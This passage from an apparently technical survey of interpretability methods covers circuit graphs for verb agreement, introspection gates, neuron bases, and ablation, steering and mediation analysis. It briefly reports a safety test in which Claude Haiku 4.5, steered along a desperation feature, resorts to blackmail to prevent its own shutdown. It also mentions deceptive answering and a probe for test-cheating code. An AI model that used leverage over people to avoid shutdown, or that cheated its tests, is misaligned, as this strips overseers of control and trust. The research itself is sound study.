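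One edge runs from a plural-noun latent in the first MLP, on the subject, to a plural-verb latent in the last attention layer, on the final token. Its average strength on sentences with a relative clause was 0.75. However, a plural subject affected the output most by suppressing a latent that favours singular verbs by default, and less by promoting plural verbs. The graphs for Pythia contained no latents that mark singular nouns, except on one set of long sentences. The same search found only one such latent in the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models seem to represent the singular as the absence of a plural mark, so a candidate feature for "number" may really be a candidate for "plural".

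The dot products with the output matrix are interpretable here. The tokens most aligned with the main plural-verb latent include "are", "do" and "have", along with French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno". This supports labeling the latent as verb forms in general rather than particular English words.

The graph also explains a mistake in verb agreement. One route carries the subject's number to the next token and from there to every later word of the clause. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the plural signal from "boys" is still present. Removing the latent that carries this signal at the final token made the model favour singular verbs more.

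Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a latent that had the expected link to the output but not to the supposed input. Setting it to a high value on the final token strongly promoted plural verbs, even after a relative clause. But without this intervention, its value there followed the number of the noun inside the clause, so it had no role in agreement with the main subject.

Their experience suggests caution about quick gradient-based estimates. In one set of sentences, ranking latents by gradient recovered only one of three plural-noun latents, although swapping the values of the other two had strong effects. On the larger models, the ranking missed important latents in the embeddings, so they tested all 16,384 in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama one by one. Marks and colleagues had similar trouble in early layers and reduced it by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values.

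Why a head attends to the subject remained unclear. In one head that carried 56% of the link between the plural-noun and plural-verb latents, removing a single latent from the query at least halved the link in 11.04% of cases, and removing a random direction did so in 11.62%. By this test, the SAEs' query latents mattered no more than random directions, although the SAEs reconstructed the queries very well. The value vectors were easier to interpret, and a single value latent often accounted for more than half of an edge.

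Some latents had nearly identical connections throughout the graph. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs had split one feature into several, which would also help explain why so many latents in McCann's data shared the label "plural nouns". In the embeddings, though, one plural-noun latent responded mainly to words for people, another to words for concrete objects, and a third to words connected with art, religion and communication, so not all of them are duplicates.

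### Gates and evidence carriers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses both kinds of link to study how a model reports changes to its own activations. The researchers added a steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered yes on about 39% of these trials and never answered yes when no vector was added.

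To find features that affect this answer, they scored each transcoder feature by

activation × write vector · (u_Yes − u_No)

and took the 200 with the most negative scores as candidate "gates". Many gates are most active when there is no injection, and they promote the answer "No". Returning the gates to their no-injection values while leaving the steering vector in place lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving them their injected values on ordinary prompts raised it from zero to at most 25.1%.

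The 200 features with the most positive scores promote "Yes" just as directly, but intervening on them had almost no effect. A strong direct link to the right word therefore did not identify the features responsible for the answer. The interventions may have had so little effect because the score uses a feature's activation and ignores how much the injection changed that activation. A feature that is equally active with and without the injection can score highly, but resetting it would do nothing.

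Something upstream had to turn the gates off. The researchers looked for earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger, correlate with detection, and satisfy

write vector of the feature · read vector of the gate < 0

They call these features evidence carriers, and there are hundreds of thousands of them. Some are specific to a concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. Removing all the carriers' contributions roughly doubled the activation of the top gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. This increase is partly expected, because the carriers were selected for suppressing the gate, but removing features with only weak links to the gate left its activation near the usual level.

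No single carrier matters much, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. The evidence therefore supports a connection between a large group of features and the gates more strongly than it supports any individual edge. The gate's response to injections was also much weaker before post-training, the training that turns the model into an assistant, which suggests that post-training built much of this mechanism.

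### Two features for "green"

Downstream features may be a better guide than promoted tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tests this on the earlier pair of "green" features, which the usual descriptions do not distinguish. When the prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word, inhibiting only one of the two features changes the answer from "Green" to "Red".

The researchers ranked each feature's downstream links by weight, adjusted for how much the linked features are active together. The feature that didn't affect the answer links to features for hexadecimal colour codes, including some that predict the next digits of a code such as #6dbe5b. The feature that affected the answer links to features for naming colours across languages and code, including one that makes the model write "green".

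This also led to the correct prediction that the apparently inactive feature, if it is about hex codes, should matter when the question asks for one. Inhibiting it on "What is the hex value of green?" changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Its lack of effect on the grass question was therefore specific to that prompt, and a researcher who tested only that prompt would have wrongly dismissed the feature.

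To see whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

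| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped about seven times as much as promoted tokens, but even the best score is closer to chance than to a perfect score. The sample of ten groups is also small, and the researchers describe such results as preliminary.

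They found a similar pattern in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use evidence of an affair to prevent its own shutdown. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but most connected to features for discussing it and only one to features for acting on it. Strengthening that last feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

### Neurons as candidates

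An edge between two SAE or transcoder features depends on vectors that a second model learned, and another training run might have produced different ones. MLP neurons' read and write vectors are part of the model being studied, so nobody has to fit them separately and the stability test is unnecessary.

Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs. Cammarata objects to the classic evidence for superposition on grounds of connectivity. In that evidence, an image model seemed to spread a "car" feature over several dog neurons for later layers to recover, but he reports that "nothing reads that combination".

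He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), groups a neuron's activations by the upstream neurons that drive them and the downstream neurons that use them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single such group or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

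They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Hard negatives would probably lower that figure, because random text is an easy comparison. A more demanding test replaced the neuron's activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

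*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a good example of what write vectors can reveal. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which explains a mixture that would otherwise look arbitrary. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. In the paper's samples, neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

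In follow-up tests of detecting harmful text, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons usually beat keyword search but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' write vectors steered the model about as well as trained steering vectors.

The main dispute is about how many neurons one has to track. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The 92.2% figure also omits a block of always-on neurons in the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting this block, the model keeps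 about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if one ranks all of them together. These results make a complete graph of neurons look impractical to read, but they don't affect the accuracy of any one neuron's weights.

Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the findings depend on the texts used. Neurons with one clear function on ordinary documents might behave differently on jailbreaks, nonsense, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The hex-code feature shows how much a change of prompt can matter.

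Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations of the image classifier AlexNet than neurons did. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's verb agreement and about 50,000 for Gemma, far more than the number of SAE latents. However, they used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream, so their comparison doesn't settle the question for the units inside an MLP, each of which has its own non-linear function and its own read and write weights.

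## Causal effect: evidence from interventions on the logit difference

To measure how much a model's answer depends on a direction, researchers change the value along that direction, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much the output changes. Weights can show that later parts of the model read the direction, but they rarely show how much it affects the answer.

### Four ways to change a direction

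Let d be a candidate direction of length 1, so that h·d is the activation's value along it. The usual interventions replace h with one of the following:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Projecting out | h − (h·d)d |
| Fixing at the mean | h − (h·d)d + md, where m is the average of h·d over reference inputs |
| Resampling | h − (h·d)d + (h̃·d)d, where h̃ is the activation on another input, picked at random |
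| Steering | h + αd |

The first three interventions are forms of ablation. They replace the value that this input produced, and they differ in what they replace it with. Steering keeps the value and adds a fixed amount α to it.

In the constructed model, L is 1.6 on "The keys to the cabinet". The interventions change it as follows:

| Coordinate | Value | Projected out or fixed at the mean | Resampled (average change) | Steered with α = 1 |
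|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 | +2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| h₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

Ablating h₄ has no effect because there is nothing to remove, but steering along it has the largest effect of all. The results differ because ablation tests whether the output depends on the current value, while steering tests whether it would respond to a different value.

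Projecting out and fixing at the mean give the same result here only because every coordinate averages zero. Suppose h₁ were 10 higher on every input and L contained a constant of −20 to compensate. Projecting out h₁, which sets it to 0, would then lower L by about 20 on every sentence, singular or plural. Fixing h₁ at its mean would remove only the difference between singular and plural sentences.

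Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Setting attention heads to zero gave noisy results, so they instead fixed each head's output at its average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task.

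With a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually subtract only the latent's contribution, which differs from projecting out its direction. In the earlier superposition example, number has direction (1, 0) and tense has direction (0.6, 0.8). If number has strength 1 and tense has strength 2, the activation is (2.2, 1.6). Subtracting number's contribution leaves (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly tense's contribution. Projecting out (1, 0) also removes part of tense's contribution, leaving (0, 1.6).

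Ablating a direction at a single layer may not remove it for good, because later layers can write it again. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore projects its candidate direction out at every layer. This ablation also changes the model's first answers, before any challenge, so the paper limits its comparison to questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

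Steering needs a scale for α because the same value can barely change the activations at one layer and overwhelm them at another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measure the distance between the original and edited activations, which lets them compare methods that define α differently.

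### Why researchers measure the logit difference

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences. The logit difference between the correct name and the other name averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of cases. But the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, presumably because the correct name has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

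Other tokens affect the probability as well. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 4 for "the". The probability of "Mary" is 71%. If an intervention raises the logit of "the" to 6, the probability of "Mary" falls to 27%, but the logit difference between the names stays at 3. A researcher who looked only at the probability might conclude that the intervention had made the model worse at picking the right name.

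Accuracy hides effects for a different reason, as it changes only when the top answer changes. In the constructed model, L averages 4 on plural sentences whose nearest noun is also plural. Projecting out h₁ lowers the average to 2, so "are" goes from about 55 times as likely as "is" to about 7 times as likely. The top answer is still "are", so accuracy would usually not change.

Logits are also easier than probabilities to divide among components. Apart from normalisation, the logit difference is the sum of the components' contributions through the residual stream, but a probability can't be split into such a sum.

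### When the logit difference misleads

When a model is very bad at a task, an intervention can shift its preference between two answers without changing what it outputs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on 200 addition questions, and it got none of them right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang recommends log-probabilities because they are more sensitive: the log-probability of the correct answer could still fall, although its average was already −7.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%. But a change among very unlikely answers isn't important just because a measure can detect it. The same caution applies to the logit difference when both tokens are improbable.

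An intervention can also change which wrong answer is the strongest competitor. Suppose the correct answer A has a logit of 3, B has 2.5 and C has 1. An intervention lowers B to 1 and raises C to 4. The difference between A and B grows from 0.5 to 2, which looks like an improvement, but the model now answers C. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses the strongest wrong answer as the competitor. In one part of the study, the interventions switched the model from one wrong answer to another 23 times and from a wrong answer to the right one 19 times.

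A shift in the logit difference can also come from the format of the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering directions with random ones under several ways of encoding the answers. The standardised effect averaged 4.94 with the original encoding and 0.00 when the encoding was reversed. If the directions had affected only the meaning of the answer, reversing the encoding should have made little difference.

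### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed early on that a probe's accuracy on a property may not predict how much removing that property affects the model. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, projected out the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it did so about 94% of the time.

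| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
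| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, but removing the phrase-boundary information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, although with only six properties they could easily have missed a real correlation.

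The result for broad parts of speech is the most convincing evidence that BERT uses the information being removed. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. When the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step, word prediction accuracy rose to 97.3%. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because it involved removing 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions. That destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions was almost as harmful.

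BERT could also see the words it was predicting in this experiment, unlike in most of its training. When the researchers hid the words, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before any intervention. Removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly in the final layer after all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that most of the processing of phrase boundaries happens in earlier layers.

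### Controls, from weak to strong

Almost any intervention changes the output a little, so an effect is informative only when compared with a control. The common controls differ in how much they share with the real intervention.

| Control | What it shares with the real intervention | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Size | Any push of this size would do the same |
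| Random directions matched to the activations' covariance | Size and natural pattern of variation | Any direction along which activations commonly vary would do the same |
| Shuffled-label directions | Data and fitting method | The method produces effective directions even from meaningless labels |
| Other active features | Activity on the same inputs | Changing anything active at this point would do the same |
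| Unrelated tasks | The intervention itself | The intervention disrupts the model in general |

The order is approximate, and the last control complements the others because it changes the task instead of the direction.

**Random directions.** In the constructed model, a step of length 1 along a random direction changes L by an amount with standard deviation

√(2² + 0² + 1² + 4²) / √768 = 4.58 / 27.7 = 0.17

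A step along h₁ changes L by 2, or 12 standard deviations. A step along h₄ changes it by 24 standard deviations, even though h₄ is dormant, and a step along the confound h₃ changes it by 6 standard deviations. The difference of class means changes L by 1.7, or 10 standard deviations, even though more than 60% of its squared length lies on the unused h₂ and the confound. All of these candidates would pass easily. Random directions are a weak control because, in a high-dimensional space, they are nearly at right angles to the directions that affect L.

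The same was true of a real model, Qwen3-4B, in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026). The random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the candidate, and pushing along them had no clear effect. But *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random pushes made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English, so one should judge a candidate's effect against how easily the model is disturbed in general.

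Two pushes of equal length can also disturb a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match directions by how much they change the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For a small push of size c along v,

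KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. They chose c separately for every direction so that the divergence was close to 0.1.

**Covariance and shuffled labels.** Multiplying a random vector by the square root of the activations' covariance matrix and rescaling it gives a random direction that matches their covariance. Directions made this way have no component along h₄, because h₄ never varies. Luo and colleagues use a related control, random mixtures of the activations' top eight principal components. For their shuffled-label control, they randomly flip the sign of the difference within each pair of examples that defines the candidate, then average the differences again.

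In Qwen3-14B, a direction meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) shifted a logit contrast between two answers by 4.23. For each control, 320 directions were drawn.

| Control | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that beat the real direction | Standard deviation of the cosine with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mixtures of top components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
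| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The comparison with random directions looks decisive, while the other two comparisons are close. The direction failed the preregistered test against shuffled signs, but many of the shuffled directions were still similar to it. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that beat it had cosines of 0.80–0.93.

Shuffling may not remove the signal. In 100 minimal pairs from the constructed model, each plural activation minus its singular partner is about (2, 2, 0, 0). If shuffling reverses 40 of the pairs, the average difference is about (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0), and rescaling it to length 1 recovers the original direction. More pairs don't help, because the average gets shorter but still points along the same line. So a candidate can fail this control because its pairs agree so well. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely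 the shuffled directions align with the candidate.

Raj found that the real steering directions did substantially better than random, shuffled-label and KL-matched ones. This may conflict less with Luo and colleagues' result than it seems. Shuffling is as likely to reverse a direction as to preserve it, so shuffled directions can have little effect on average even if some are very effective.

A large effect also doesn't show that only one direction can produce it. When Luo and colleagues pooled all their controls, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real direction produced 73% of its effect. The random directions produced 26% on average, so part of the shift came from disturbing the model in any direction. Reversing the real direction shifted the contrast by −3.90, so its sign mattered too.

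Luo and colleagues then applied their directions to unrelated tasks involving new facts, with one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four cases, the model resisted the wrong user more. In three, it also did worse when the user was right, which suggests a tendency to disagree with the user rather than a preference for facts.

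Raj chose steering strengths that were expected to lower scores by at most one percentage point on any of three general benchmarks. On new questions, only 37.5% of these settings still had their effect and stayed within that limit, compared with 72.7% when the limit was three points. Some still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks. Finding little or no harm on a few unrelated tasks is therefore limited evidence that an intervention is specific.

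### Which features carry a probe's effect

A probe direction may pass these controls as a whole even if much of it has no causal effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, and it answered each factual statement with "True" or "False". The probe's AUROC was 0.98.

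They ranked 16,384 SAE latents twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by the gradient of

logit(True) − logit(False)

with respect to the latent. Only 12 of the top 100 latents appeared on both lists. They removed groups of latents and counted how often the sign of the logit difference changed.

| Removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Full probe direction | 18.1% |
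| 16 latents high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% |

Removing the probe-aligned latents affected the answers less than removing the shared ones, and the size of the change to the activation doesn't explain why. Removing the probe-aligned latents took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared ones, and moved the probe's reading about three times as much.

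One reason is that alignment ignores whether a latent is active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by their contribution to the probe's reading, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the full direction. Removing 16 latents chosen by gradient alone flipped only 5.4%. Probes can therefore help find features that the model uses, as long as the selection accounts for activity.

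The random control is weak here because most latents are inactive on any given token, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. The shared latents also had an advantage, since the researchers chose them partly by their gradient on the same logit difference. On statements that played no part in the selection, the gap remained but was smaller than in the table. Removing 28 shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing 28 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

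The effect also does not establish that these latents represent truth. Intervening on the shared latents flipped the model's answer on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model uses the latents to choose between the two words, but they could represent a tendency to say "True" just as well as the truth of the statement.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe for code that cheats on its tests. The SAE's reconstruction retained only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing probe-aligned latents changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. One has to check that the SAE's dictionary contains the signal a probe uses before testing the probe through SAE latents.

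### Predicting an effect from correlations

In the constructed model, we can use natural text to predict the effect of a push by regressing L on each coordinate alone. The slope is the predicted change in L per unit of the coordinate.

| Coordinate | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3.4 | 2 |
| h₂ | 3.8 | 0 |
| h₃ | 3.4 | 1 |
| h₄ | none available | 4 |

The first three predictions are too high because the coordinates are correlated with z and with each other. The regression gives no information about h₄'s weight, since the data from natural text would be the same if that weight were −4.

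Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this last point. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction along which it never naturally varies, no statistic computed from natural activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the effect. The model's gradients can determine both, at least for small changes.

In four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient-predicted effect of a push along a selected latent was typically only 3–5% of the probe's coefficient. For small pushes, the actual effect matched the gradient's prediction almost perfectly. Gradients still predicted the effect better than probes did when the push was as large as the latent's highest natural activation. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half.

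The probes failed partly because they read only the final token, where many of the selected latents were never active. Ablating such a latent changes activations at earlier tokens, and through them the answer, but the probe predicts no change. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable predicted effect that the probe missed entirely or almost entirely for this reason.

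For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that a correlational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though it changed the activation only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

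These experiments probably overstate how severe the problem would be with more data. They compared at most 11 prompts at a time. The activations from so few prompts can vary along at most ten directions, so nearly any push moves them outside those directions. The experiments also measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change even when the logit difference between that answer and a particular competing one stays the same.

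### Selected features against other active ones

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger control than random latents from the whole dictionary. They looked for latents in Gemma 3 1B and 4B that predict errors on eight multiple-choice datasets. They discarded those that mostly followed the option letters, the prompt template, the order of the answers or the topic, and selected 55 for testing. Then they changed one latent at a time by

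h′ = h + (τ − z)d

where z is the latent's activation and τ is its new value. They set τ to zero, to the latent's mean, or to one, two or four standard deviations above z. The controls were random latents that were also active on the test prompts. The table gives the average size of the change in the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer, ignoring its sign.

| Tokens changed | Selected latents | Random active latents |
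|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| Final token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

At the final token, the random latents had more effect than the selected ones. The selected latents did better on the question and the options, but their advantage remained clear only on the options after adjusting for the size of the change and other differences.

Positive and negative changes nearly cancelled out, so the selected latents didn't consistently push the model towards or away from the right answer. When the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers, the direction of the latents' effects was no more consistent than that of the controls' effects. It is therefore hard to defend a claim about what the latents do, even where their effects were larger than the controls'.

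The interventions rarely changed an answer. Across the question and the options, interventions on selected latents corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for the controls. These were 35 corrections in about 41,000 interventions, and they came from only 14 combinations of latent and prompt. Another 36 answers changed from right to wrong.

A larger shift in the logits didn't bring more corrections. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an existing method for detecting hallucinations, and its latents moved the correct answer's lead by 1.76 on average but didn't correct significantly more errors than random latents did. These latents were active on more than half of the prompts, while the typical selected latent was active on about one in 750, so the two groups are far from matched.

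### Effects beyond the task

Huang's study of attention heads shows that a result can hold up against random controls without being specific. GPT-2 small had to complete a repeated list of four words, for example by continuing "apple chair river stone. apple chair river" with "stone". Huang ablated each of the model's 144 heads, picked the five with the largest effects on 100 examples, and tested them on another 100.

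On the new examples, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random groups of five heads had as large an effect as the selected five.

To test specificity, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on the addition questions from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). A larger run with 500 examples, planned in advance, confirmed the effect on copying, but the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The study therefore shows that the heads affect copying, but not that the effect is specific to copying. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

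Addition is a poor comparison task because the model could not do it even before the intervention. A task about as difficult as copying would give a fairer test.

Huang also found that a natural-looking piece of code for ablating a head ablated the wrong thing. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The faulty code zeroed one head's share of the coordinates after this multiplication instead of before it, when every coordinate already contained contributions from all the heads. The faulty and correct versions gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.057) and had none of their top five heads in common.

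### Compensation by other components

A model may use a component even if ablating it has only a small effect, because other components can compensate. Wang and colleagues found several heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, others that normally don't copy the name, which they called "backup name mover heads", started to do so. If ablating a head removes 2 from the logit difference and backups restore 1.5, the measured effect is only 0.5.

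Compensation differs from ordinary redundancy. In the constructed model, removing h₁ doesn't change the other terms in L, and the model still favours "are" on most plural sentences because those terms already favoured it. When a model compensates, the rest of it behaves differently after the ablation, so the experiment measures a computation that the intact model doesn't perform.

Researchers can look for compensation by ablating several components together, or by checking whether later components change when an earlier one is ablated. Some components also lower the correct answer's logit. Wang and colleagues found two heads that do this for the correct name, and they suspect that these heads help prevent overconfident predictions. Ablating heads that raise the logit together with heads that lower it could have little net effect, even if each head matters.

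### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can produce an activation that the model would never compute itself. Setting a head's output to zero does this, as Huang acknowledges, and so does pushing an activation far along a direction. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such changes may still be reasonable because components add their contributions to the residual stream. But in their experiments, interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model to mention a topic worked better. A change in the logit difference is hard to interpret when the model no longer produces sensible text.

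Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. This is a minimal check, since a disrupted model could still use those words while answering badly.

Measuring each step in units of natural variation is a useful safeguard. In the constructed model, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for h₁, 1 for h₂ and h₃, and 0 for h₄.

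| Coordinate | Change in L for a step of 1 | Change in L for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 2.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 |
| h₄ | 4 | 0 |

On this scale the dormant direction drops from first place to no effect, although the confound is unchanged.

An intervention can keep each coordinate within its own range and still produce an unnatural combination. If we set h₁ to −1 on a plural sentence, h₂ is still +1. Both values are common, but natural text almost never produces them together. This mismatch doesn't matter in the constructed model, because L is a sum. In a real transformer, later layers are not linear, so part of the measured effect could be their response to the mismatch rather than to the change in h₁.

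## Mediation: evidence that the model's own computation passes through the direction

A candidate has a causal effect if changing it changes the output, so even the dormant direction h₄ in the constructed model has one. For mediation, the candidate must also change in response to the input, and that change must carry the property's effect to the output.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions come from research on people. In a standard example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

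To measure the direct effect, researchers compare patients with and without the drug while holding their aspirin intake fixed. A controlled direct effect fixes the aspirin at a dose the researchers choose, while a natural direct effect fixes it at the dose each patient would have taken without the drug. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) finds all the notions of direct effect now in use in Robins's early papers, including the controlled direct effect in 1986. The indirect effect has only a natural version, because fixing the aspirin at any dose leaves the drug's direct action in place. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave formulas for the natural effects that also work when the relationships are not linear.

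In the constructed model, the cause is the number of the subject, z. Write M(z) for the value a candidate takes by itself when the subject's number is z. Write L(z, m) for the logit difference when the subject's number is z and the researcher sets the candidate to m. Everything else about the sentence stays the same. Changing the subject from singular (−1) to plural (+1) then has these effects:

- Total effect = L(1, M(1)) − L(−1, M(−1))
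- Direct effect = L(1, M(−1)) − L(−1, M(−1))
- Indirect effect = L(−1, M(1)) − L(−1, M(−1))

The direct effect is the change in the model's output when we change the sentence but hold the candidate at its old value. The indirect effect is the change in output when we keep the sentence but set the candidate to the value it takes on the new sentence, an operation called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines all three effects this way for neural networks.

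Take "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and suppose that the noise in h₁ is −0.2 on both. With h₁ as the candidate, the four possible runs are:

| Sentence | h₁ comes from | h₁ | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | "key" | −1.2 | −4.4 |
| "keys" | "keys" | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| "keys" | "key" | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| "key" | "keys" | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The total effect is 1.6 − (−4.4) = 6. The indirect effect is −0.4 − (−4.4) = 4, and the direct effect is −2.4 − (−4.4) = 2. So h₁ carries two thirds of the effect, and the other third bypasses the layer. The other three candidates have indirect effects of 0 because no later layer reads h₂, h₃ depends on the nearest noun, which is "cabinet" in both sentences, and h₄ doesn't change. The patched "key" sentence still slightly favours "is", so a researcher who counted only changed answers would miss h₁ on this pair.

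Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because L is a sum. Pearl shows that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from plural back to singular.

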